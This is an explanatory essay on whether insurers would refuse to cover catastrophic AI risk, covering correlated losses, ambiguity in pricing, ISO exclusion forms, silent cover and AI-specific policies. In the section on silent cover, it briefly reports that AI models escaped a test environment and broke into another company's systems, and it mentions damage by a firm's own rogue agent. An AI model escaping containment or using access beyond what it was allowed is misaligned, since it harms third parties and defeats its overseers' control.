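# Would insurers refuse to cover catastrophic AI risk, and would refusal deter developers?

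## The question and the insurance terms it needs

A firm that buys insurance pays a fixed sum each year, and the insurer agrees to pay for certain losses if they happen. Some losses are so large, or would hit so many customers at once, that no private insurer will agree to pay for them. A firm that faces such a loss has to keep the risk, shift it to someone else or give up the activity. Catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, such as an engineered disease or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, may be a loss of this kind.

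Even if insurers refused to cover catastrophic AI harm, their refusal might not deter AI developers. Developers might carry on as before because they are rich enough to do without the cover or because they expect somebody else to end up paying.

Refusal could even make a developer less careful. Insurers inspect their customers, charge the careless ones more and turn the worst away, and a developer with no insurer faces none of that pressure. But insurance also weakens a firm's reason to take care, since another company pays for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that buying insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for the moral hazard it creates. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a stake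 in the answer.

### One firm and its $10 million policy

A hypothetical software company sells hospitals an AI tool for booking appointments. It rents access to the model inside the tool from a large AI developer rather than training its own. It owns about $15 million in assets and buys $10 million of liability insurance.

Liability insurance pays for harm to other people for which the policyholder is legally responsible, and it usually pays the policyholder's lawyers too. Property insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as servers destroyed in a fire. A large AI accident could lead to claims on both. The developer's liability insurer would pay the people who sue, while the victims' own insurers would pay for their ruined equipment and lost business. So an insurer that has never sold a policy to an AI developer can still lose money when an AI system fails.

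The premium is the price of the policy, say $100,000 a year. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a premium as money charged for cover "reflecting expectation of loss". An insurer that expects to pay out $70,000 in an average year can charge $100,000 to cover those claims, its costs and a profit. Without an estimate of its losses, an insurer has no basis for setting a premium.

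The $10 million is the policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay in the year. Suppose the tool loses a surgeon's schedule, and one hospital sues and wins $4 million. The company pays the first $250,000, its deductible, and the insurer pays the remaining $3.75 million, so the claim bankrupts neither of them.

Later that year a faulty update wipes the records of 50 hospitals, and each of them sues and wins $1 million, so the company owes $50 million. Its policy has $6.25 million left for the year, but the insurer pays only $5 million because the contract caps each claim at that amount and counts all lawsuits arising from one error as a single claim. Trout gives the same arithmetic for a data breach, where 50 lawsuits under a $5 million per-claim limit cost the insurer $5 million in total. The company owes the other $45 million but owns less than $15 million, so it goes bankrupt. The hospitals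 collect less than $20 million between them, and they absorb the remaining loss of more than $30 million or claim on their own policies.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. The owners would lose about $15 million whether the error costs the hospitals $50 million or $500 million, so they have little financial reason to spend more to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

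When the policy comes up for renewal, the insurer adds an exclusion (a clause that removes cover for a named kind of loss) for anything arising from AI. Until then the policy had not mentioned AI, so the company had silent cover, which exists only because nobody thought to write the risk in or out. Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers a reason to state in writing whether they cover AI. An exclusion leaves the company to bear the whole of an excluded loss, not just the part above the policy's limit. After the renewal, the insurer would pay nothing even on the $4 million claim, although the company could still truthfully say that it has $10 million of liability insurance.

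Insurers buy insurance themselves, called reinsurance. On the 50-hospital claim, the insurer might pay the first $2 million and a reinsurer the other $3 million. If reinsurers stop accepting AI losses, the insurer has to cover the full amount alone or write an exclusion into its customers' policies. The booking company can therefore lose its cover because of a decision by a reinsurer it has never dealt with. Capacity is the total amount that insurers and reinsurers together will put at risk on one kind of loss.

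A company that cannot buy cover can self-insure, which means bearing the risk itself, whether or not it sets money aside for losses. According to NAIC, firms often do this for losses that are frequent and small. Self-insurance works poorly for a rare, enormous loss, which may occur before the firm has saved enough to pay for it.

Some firms go further and set up their own insurance company, called a captive. NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* describes captives as "essentially a form of self-insurance". If the booking company puts $3 million into a captive and the captive pays out $3 million, the owners are $3 million poorer, just as they would have been with no policy. However, the captive can buy reinsurance, which moves some of the risk outside. Several firms can also own a captive together and share each other's losses, though that helps less if one event hits all of them.

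The last term is the backstop, a government's promise to pay losses above an agreed amount that private insurers cover. A backstop applies to a whole class of risk rather than a single policy. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that taxpayers are exposed even without such a promise, because governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving disaster victims without help.

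### Three sizes of AI loss

Arguments about insuring "AI risk" often go wrong because the phrase covers both a chatbot's false statement and human extinction.

Smaller AI losses lead to ordinary claims, for example when a chatbot defames somebody or an image generator reproduces a photographer's work. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. These losses are much like the ones insurers already handle. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI loss with six standard tests of insurability, including whether losses occur independently and whether there is a limit to how large a loss can be. False statements by a model and copyright infringement substantially met all six.

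Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for rare, severe events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) judge that events costing up to the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can bear. That judgement is about what insurers might cover if they chose to, and does not mean that any of them sells such cover to AI developers today.

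Societal-scale losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, a war, or a biological attack with mass casualties, are larger still. Trout and colleagues put the threshold at $50 billion as a rule of thumb, and they regard such losses as all but uninsurable in private markets. Losses between the low tens of billions and $50 billion are a grey area, probably unavoidably, because no AI loss of that size has tested the market.

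Governments could pay for some societal-scale losses, but not for human extinction, which would leave no claimant, court or treasury. Trout wrote in the 2024 paper that governments are "also judgment-proof" in the face of such risks. A developer could still pay a compulsory fee in proportion to the danger it creates, but the fee would work as a tax on risk-taking rather than as insurance in any useful sense.

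Lawmakers use "catastrophic" in yet another sense. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. A $1 billion property loss is well within the range that private insurers might cover, but many writers on AI policy use "catastrophic" to mean societal-scale. The claim that catastrophic AI risk is uninsurable therefore can't be assessed without specifying the size of the loss, since it is doubtful at $1 billion and very plausible at $100 billion. A workable definition of a catastrophic AI loss is harm from one AI-related cause that runs to billions of dollars or mass casualties.

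The phrase "from one cause" matters because a single fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses rely on the same model, and a hidden fault in it costs each of them $5 million. Each claim looks manageable by itself, but together they total $50 billion and arrive in the same week. Insurers call this a correlated loss, and it can turn ordinary claims into a societal-scale loss. Leung and colleagues found no publicly described insurance product that covers such a loss across many policyholders.

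### Developers and deployers

Most news about insurers backing away from AI is about deployers, the businesses that use or build on a model another company trained. A hospital group with an AI receptionist is a deployer, and so is the booking company. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) makes the same distinction by limiting its definition of catastrophic risk to risks from a frontier developer's activities.

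News about deployers is weak evidence about developers. An insurer's refusal to pay for architects' mistakes in AI-drawn plans doesn't show whether OpenAI could buy cover against a cyberattack carried out with its model, or whether it would want to. Deployers and developers also control different things. An architect decides whether to trust a drawing, while a developer decides how to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it, and the developer's decisions bear most on catastrophic harm. Trout sees a growing consensus among legal scholars, with many caveats, that developers can usually prevent AI losses more cheaply than users can.

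Still, a deployer's loss of cover can affect the developer. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails. A deployer with that exclusion must bear such losses itself, which gives it a reason to sue the developer, to demand a contractual promise of compensation, or to buy less AI.

### From an insurer's refusal to a developer's conduct

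The idea that refusal would restrain AI developers depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can insurers price the loss and carry it? They need some estimate of how likely and how large it is, and enough capital to pay.
2. Do insurers exclude it? Some insurers exclude losses that others happily cover, and Leung and colleagues treat an exclusion as a business choice rather than proof that a risk is uninsurable. Silent cover can also leave an insurer holding a risk that it would never knowingly have sold.
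3. Does the developer need the cover? A company with enough money may not, and a company that never had the cover loses nothing when insurers rule it out.
4. Who pays instead? It could be the developer, its investors or its captive, but it could also be the victims, the victims' own insurers or the taxpayer.
5. Does the developer then act differently?

Economists distinguish how carefully a person does something risky from how much of it they do. For a driver, this is the difference between driving each mile more cautiously and driving fewer miles. A developer that loses its cover might test each model for longer, or it might train and release fewer models. It might also do neither and let the risk fall on other people.

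Losing cover could change a developer's behaviour by two routes. On the price route, the developer responds to bearing more of the expected cost of the harm. On the permission route, it responds to a law, lender, customer or port that requires proof of insurance before business can go ahead.

The two routes can affect the booking company differently. Without insurance, it has more of its own money at stake, up to its full $15 million. The price route provides no further deterrence beyond that amount, however many hospitals the company might harm. But if the hospitals refuse to sign with any supplier that lacks $5 million of liability insurance, the company loses its sales as soon as the insurer withdraws, whatever its owners think of the risk.

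Frontier developers already face a version of this demand. According to Trout, they practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large business customers. But these policies almost always exclude some of the worst outcomes, including the failure of critical infrastructure. A customer that asks only for a certificate of insurance will accept a policy that excludes such a disaster, so the developer can keep selling.

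## Why a correlated loss can be impossible to insure

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss makes another's no more or less likely. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million. On average 100 customers claim each year, so the insurer expects to pay out $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total is rarely far from that figure, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about $10 million. An insurer that charges each customer $13,000 a year collects $130 million, and claims exceed that in fewer than one year in 400.

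Now suppose that all 10,000 customers depend on the same software, and that their only risk is a fault in it, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year. Each customer faces the same odds as before, and the insurer's expected payout is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. It would need 77 years of premiums to save that much, and the fault could appear in the first year.

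Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. For n policies with the same odds, the variance of the total loss (the square of its standard deviation) is:

Variance of total = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy, about $99,500 in the example, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. ρ is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always occur together. The formula multiplies ρ by almost 10,000, so a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the total loss from $10 million to $100 million.

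When losses are correlated, selling more policies eventually stops reducing an insurer's risk relative to its expected payout. With independent losses, an insurer that grows from 10,000 policies to a million cuts the standard deviation of its total payout from 10% of the expected payout to 1%. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between losses, the standard deviation stays at about 100% of the expected payout however many policies the insurer adds.

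A correlation that small is also very hard to notice. It arises, for example, if 99% of expected losses are ordinary and independent, and the other 1% comes from a shared fault that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of hitting every customer. An insurer could operate for 50 years with only a 0.5% chance of seeing the fault. Its claims records would look just like those of an insurer whose customers were independent, yet it would be exposed to a $10 billion bill.

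### The cost of standing behind a large limit

A single enormous policy creates the same problem as thousands of correlated ones. Suppose a frontier developer wants a policy with a $20 billion limit, and everyone agrees that the catastrophe it covers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. But if the insurer has no other policies to pool with this one, it needs access to the full $20 billion, and the investors who supply that money want a return for putting it at risk. At 8%, that return is $1.6 billion a year, or 80 times the expected loss. The premium comes to about $1.62 billion, or 8.1% of the limit, before the insurer's own expenses.

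The 8% is an assumed figure for the return investors want on top of the interest their money earns in safe bonds. At 4%, the charge would still be $800 million. The only uncertainty in the example is whether the disaster happens, so better data would not lower the price.

Diversification lowers the yearly charge for capital. Suppose the insurer sells ten such policies against unrelated disasters, such as an earthquake in Tokyo and a hurricane in Florida. The chance that two or more strike in the same year is about 1 in 22,000, so one fund of $20 billion can back all ten policies with little danger of running short. Each customer then pays for a tenth of the capital, and the yearly charge falls from $1.6 billion to $160 million. Reinsurers do roughly this when they insure rare risks from around the world.

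If the ten policies all cover businesses that run on the same AI model, one fault can trigger all ten. The insurer then needs $200 billion instead of $20 billion, and each customer's capital charge goes back up to $1.6 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. AI policies spread over hospitals, banks and law firms may therefore be much less varied than they look. Ten rival developers wouldn't be independent risks either if the same method of attack worked on all their models.

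AI losses might also coincide with the insurer's other losses. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, warns that AI losses can spread quickly between customers and hit many kinds of insurance at once. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could produce claims for spoiled stock, closed factories and injured people. The insurer's investments could also lose value. Trout and colleagues think that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Insurers would then be selling shares and bonds to pay claims while the prices of both were falling.

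### When nobody knows the odds

Experts disagree about the odds of a catastrophic AI loss. Trout finds little consensus among AI experts even on whether frontier systems could soon cause major catastrophes. Economists call a probability ambiguous when there is too little data to estimate it or when experts disagree about it, and several teams have surveyed insurance professionals on how ambiguity affects the premiums they charge.

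In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) surveyed actuaries (who estimate losses and recommend a price), underwriters (who decide whether to sell and for how much) and reinsurers. The survey compared risks whose probability was well established with risks whose probability experts disagreed about widely, and losses of known size with losses that could fall anywhere in a range. All three groups recommended considerably higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous or the size of the loss was uncertain.

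Some actuaries wrote their calculations on the form. One priced a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss twice. When the probability was well established, the actuary asked for $35,000, exactly the expected loss. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied the expected loss by a "confidence factor" of 1.25 and asked for $43,750. Another actuary priced an ambiguous 1% chance of a $100,000 loss by multiplying the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounding up to $1,450. The first actuary's answers are better evidence that ambiguity raises premiums, because the same person priced both versions and the second actuary's multiplier may include ordinary business costs.

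In another survey, reported in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries recommended higher prices when the probability of a breakdown was ambiguous, and higher prices again when breakdowns were correlated rather than independent. Ambiguity raised their recommended price even when breakdowns were perfectly correlated, which the standard economic theory of choice under risk can't explain. With perfect correlation, the seller faces a single gamble in which every machine fails or none does. If one expert puts the chance of failure at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the seller trusts them equally, then under the theory the seller should charge the same price as if both had said 20%.

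When losses are independent, insurers have a good reason to charge for ambiguity, because an insurer that misjudges the odds misjudges them for every policy at once. If the true yearly chance of a loss in the earlier example of 10,000 policies is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the standard deviation rises from $10 million to $51 million. Ambiguity about the odds has the same effect on the insurer as correlation between the losses.

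Competition gives insurers another reason for caution. When several insurers estimate the same uncertain risk and the cheapest quote wins, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most. Margins for ambiguity can also compound. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an underwriter may add one without realising that the actuary already has, and reinsurers add their own. Three successive margins of 25% would nearly double the price.

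The source of the ambiguity also affects the price. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2012), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, found that insurers charged more for flood and hurricane cover when experts contradicted each other than when the estimate was vague, though the difference was smaller for fire. On that evidence, AI catastrophe is close to the worst case for insurers, because experts on it often contradict each other.

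All these figures are answers to hypothetical questions, from people with no money at stake. A surcharge of 25% or even 100% also makes cover expensive, but still obtainable. However, Kunreuther and colleagues report that some respondents said, without being asked, that they would rather not insure very ambiguous risks at all. One explanation is what they call a safety-first rule, under which an insurer decides in advance the highest chance of insolvency it will accept and takes on a new risk only if it can stay below that limit.

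The rule can lead an insurer to refuse cover because it is unsure of the odds. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 software users has $2 billion in reserves and will accept no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of going bust in a year. If the shared fault has a 1-in-100 chance, the insurer must be able to survive it, so it needs another $8 billion in premiums. It would have to charge each customer an absurd $800,000 for $1 million of cover. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the fault alone doesn't exceed the insurer's limit, and it can charge something much closer to the expected loss. An insurer that can't tell whether the odds are 1 in 100 or 1 in 2,000 can't choose between those prices, and it may sensibly decline.

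Something similar happened with underground fuel tanks. Around 1990 the United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter were leaking. Without regular inspections, insurers could not estimate the chance of a leak, and a cleanup might cost $7,500 or more than $1 million. Most insurers did not offer coverage, and states set up their own funds, which by one estimate charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged.

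### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable, and the industry still uses them. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
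| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Bad code could cause massive, possibly systemic disruption |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Potentially high, including regulatory fines |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little more about the risk than the insurer does | Insurers struggle to check how firms manage their AI |
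| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts smaller firms |
| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough for customers | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover less acceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

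Jia and colleagues' short summary of their study names maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the criteria that generative AI challenges most. Their full text adds that all the major failures are among the actuarial criteria, the first five in the table. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists loss frequency instead of average loss. It also counts five further criteria under strain in one passage and six in another. The original list is more reliable, particularly because Jia and colleagues expect the shortage of losses to resolve itself.

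The assessment is limited evidence about catastrophic AI risk. Jia and colleagues call their grades subjective, and they studied commercial risks to businesses, leaving wider harms to society for separate research. They also graded generative AI as a single risk, so a copyright claim and an economy-wide outage share one grade. That probably explains why Leung and colleagues, who graded each kind of AI loss separately, found copyright claims and false statements largely insurable.

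Insurers can sometimes cover a risk that fails a criterion for insurability. They can limit their exposure to an enormous possible loss by selling policies with low limits, and they can reduce information asymmetry by requiring audits before they sell. Jia and colleagues expect insurance for generative AI to grow much as cyber insurance did, from narrow policies with low limits. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic failure and thinks the others would be easier to fix once insurers could see what their customers were doing. This seems right for ordinary losses, but a low limit on each policy doesn't protect an insurer from 10,000 claims in the same week, and an audit doesn't reduce the capital the insurer must hold against those claims.

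### How much cover exists

Trout estimates that the largest property and liability policies, bought by customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, cover losses in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but their total coverage is "certainly no greater than $20 billion". No company buys more than this even for well-understood risks, so it is a generous upper limit for AI.

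The ceiling is low relative to insurers' surplus, the amount by which their assets exceed what they owe, because that surplus already backs every insured house, car and factory in the country. US property and casualty insurers, which sell most cover other than life and health insurance, hold a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $20 billion loss is under 2% of it. But Trout roughly estimates that the limits on all the policies it backs add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion, around 30 or 40 times the surplus. Insurers can safely promise that much only because the claims don't all arrive together. A correlated AI loss is dangerous to them because it would bring many claims at once.

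No single insurer can draw on the whole $1.1 trillion, because the money belongs to many separate companies. Regulators also step in well before a company's capital runs out. A company with $10 billion in surplus would be reckless to risk half of it on one AI developer.

The available limits for AI itself are far smaller. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout judges from conversations with insurers that if the law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, a few large insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects insurers not to supply limits far above $500 million.

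Trout and colleagues believe coverage limits could reach the billions by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on safety standards. For the largest losses, they look to alternatives to ordinary insurance, such as catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a named disaster happens. These bonds bring in capital that insurers don't have, but buyers would want high interest if an AI disaster was likely to cause heavy losses on their other investments too.

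### The nuclear insurers' estimate

Insurers might manage AI better than the theory suggests, since they have handled some rare disasters well. Trout reviewed how they had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that they do well with dangers they recognise but can't measure exactly, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of. During Covid-19, for example, life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through fairly well, while insurers covering lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

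Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated the accident rate implied by the premiums nuclear insurers charged. It was about one serious accident, meaning damage to the reactor core, for every 400 years that a reactor runs. The US government's Rasmussen Report had put the rate at one for every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and an accident every 200. A 1992 study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the accidents that had actually happened, and by Trout's account the insurers' figure was the more accurate, even though they had hardly any claims to learn from.

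This is impressive, but a premium covers the cost of capital and a margin for ambiguity as well as the expected loss. The same method, applied crudely to the $20 billion policy and its $1.62 billion premium, would imply a disaster every 12 years, although everyone in that example believed the rate was one every 1,000. A careful study can subtract those two amounts, but it has to assume how large they were. The nuclear insurers may have understood the danger better than the government did, or they may have charged a cautious price that later turned out to match the facts.

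The nuclear insurers also priced only a small part of the risk. Policy limits protected them from the worst accidents, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided government cover for losses above the private cover. The insurers' maximum cover has hardly grown since then, after adjusting for inflation. They were right about how often reactors fail, but they were still unwilling to insure against the destruction of a city.

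Reactors also change slowly, so the accident record of one decade is a fair guide to the next. Past losses are a worse guide for AI, which changes much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by themselves doubles roughly every four months, and they warn that risk models built on past claims will always lag behind. They propose that insurers test the AI systems directly and use the scores in place of a claims history. That could work well for estimating how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but it is much less promising for a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year, which no reasonable amount of testing is likely to reveal.

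### Refusals, limits and prices

People call a risk uninsurable when insurers refuse it at any price, refuse to cover it above a certain limit, or quote a price that nobody will pay. The developer lacks adequate cover in each case, but for different reasons.

Insurers are likely to refuse cover at any price when one event could bankrupt them and they can't tell how likely it is. American insurers' recent filings to exclude AI from standard policies look like refusals of this kind, though an insurer may exclude a risk from one policy to sell cover for it in another.

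Trout expects something closer to a partial refusal, in which insurers cover frontier developers only up to a limit. A developer with $300 million of catastrophe cover would have an insurer with a real interest in preventing accidents. But if the developer caused $20 billion of harm, the policy would pay 1.5% of it.

When the price is the obstacle, the insurer makes an offer and the customer turns it down. A rich developer might well prefer to bear an expected loss of $20 million a year than to pay $1.62 billion to insure against it. Ambiguity widens the gap between the two prices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) had economically sophisticated people, including actuaries, set prices as both buyers and sellers of insurance. The participants were more averse to ambiguity as sellers, so the lowest price an insurer will accept can easily be higher than the most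 a customer will pay, even when both have the same information.

A judgment-proof developer may even turn down a fair price. Suppose it has $5 billion in assets and faces the same 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. An insurer covering the full harm would have to charge at least $20 million a year, even if it added nothing for capital, ambiguity or expenses, so the developer would save money on average by going uninsured.

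## What insurers exclude and what they still sell for AI

In 2026 American insurers gained permission to exclude AI losses from many kinds of business policies, though it is much less clear how often they have done so. Most of those policies belong to businesses that deploy AI rather than to frontier developers.

### How an AI exclusion gets into a policy

Most American insurers base their business policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports an estimate that roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. An insurer that wants to exclude a new risk can therefore use a ready-made clause instead of writing its own.

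The insurer files the clause with the insurance regulator in each state where it hopes to use it. In some states, the insurer can treat the clause as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it within a set time, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. The insurer can then add the clause when a customer's policy renews. A business that renewed in December 2025 would have kept its old wording for nearly all of 2026, even if its insurer adopted the exclusion on January 1.

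ISO's generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026. They amend general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures people, damages their property or defames them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation and invasion of privacy) where they arise out of generative AI.
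- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products a business has sold and work it has finished.

A frontier developer's product is the model, so CG 40 47 would remove coverage for nearly everything that makes the business dangerous. The policy would still cover accidents unrelated to the model, such as a visitor slipping in the lobby.

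The exclusion forms are broad. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes ISO's definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The exclusions can also apply when the link between the AI and the harm is slight. According to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that incidental use of AI may be enough to exclude a claim.

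However, the three ISO forms don't amend other kinds of policy, such as errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes. If the hospital booking company's chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a drug and the patient is hurt, CG 40 47 removes the cover. But if a hospital sues the company only for lost income, the claim would normally fall under E&O insurance.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own clause for E&O insurance, for directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against executives, and for fiduciary insurance, which covers the mishandling of staff benefit plans. The clause excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" would let Berkley refuse a claim as soon as the person suing mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the loss.

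ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting another exclusion, for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The new draft suggests some doubt about whether the existing definition covers an agent's actions, such as deleting a database or transferring money, since these aren't obviously "content or responses".

### Permission to exclude and actual use

Regulators have rarely rejected AI exclusions. As of April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI, according to CSIS's account of The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. Big “I” reports a much lower figure from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, which found that regulators had approved just over 41% of generative AI exclusions and rejected under 1%. The two counts may not conflict, because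 if the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved about 98% of those they had ruled on. The rejections mostly concerned overbroad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

The largest published count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, compared with none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. These are records of filings, so a single form filed in 30 states would presumably be counted 30 times. "In force" means only that an insurer may use the form, so all of its customers could have the exclusion in their policies, or none.

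Insurers often file clauses they have no immediate plan to use. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may keep for customers who look especially risky. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that AIG, one of the largest American insurers, filed generative AI exclusions but told the Financial Times it "has no plans to implement them at this time". Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

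There seems to be no public count of the policies that carry an AI exclusion. Some certainly do, since the law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy. The firm also reminds customers that they can negotiate such clauses. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the replacement cover. Nearly every business now uses AI somewhere, so an insurer that excludes it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Some insurers will probably keep the cover and charge more for it.

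Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which matter most for large losses because they start paying when a customer's main policy has reached its limit. Suppose a company has a $5 million main policy and $20 million of excess cover. If only the excess insurer adopts the exclusion, small AI claims are still covered, but the most the company can recover for a large one falls from $25 million to $5 million. CSIS describes a similar effect in cyber and E&O policies, where some insurers now cap AI losses below the limit that applies to other losses.

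Fear of catastrophe is at most part of the reason for these exclusions. According to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, most AI lawsuits so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. The number of such suits grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the broker Gallagher. An insurer could want to exclude these claims without considering catastrophic risk at all. Brokers also worry about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

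### Cover that survives through silence

Older policies may still pay for AI losses if the insurer hasn't attached an exclusion. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how general liability, professional and cyber policies paid for these losses for years. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), directors and officers (D&O) insurance may pay when investors sue a company for exaggerating its AI, and cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupts a supply chain.

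The insurer Chubb, which has sought permission to exclude AI, tells corporate customers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or bodily injury. Such incidents would be hard to separate from the losses Chubb has always covered.

The amount of silent cover may be very large. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in cover that nobody had priced. AIUC has a stake in that figure, but the share is unlikely to be small because explicit AI products are so new.

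Silent cover is more valuable because courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. When hacking losses began to mount, businesses successfully argued that their ordinary policies covered those losses because no clause excluded them. This argument is weaker once an insurer adds an AI exclusion, although customers can still dispute what "arising out of" means. Some may also argue that such a broad exclusion makes their cover illusory, meaning that they bought a policy that would almost never pay out. No leading case has yet settled how courts will read the AI clauses.

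Old policy definitions can also leave damage by AI uncovered. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that a review that drew on about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and E&O policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the policy might not pay for damage done by a company's own rogue agent.

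### Policies written for AI

A small market sells policies that cover AI by name. Its main products differ in what triggers a payment.

| Product | What triggers payment | Intended customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model misses an agreed level of performance | Businesses that guarantee an AI tool's performance to their customers |
| Armilla AI liability | The AI underperforms, gives false output or breaks regulations | Businesses that sell or use AI |
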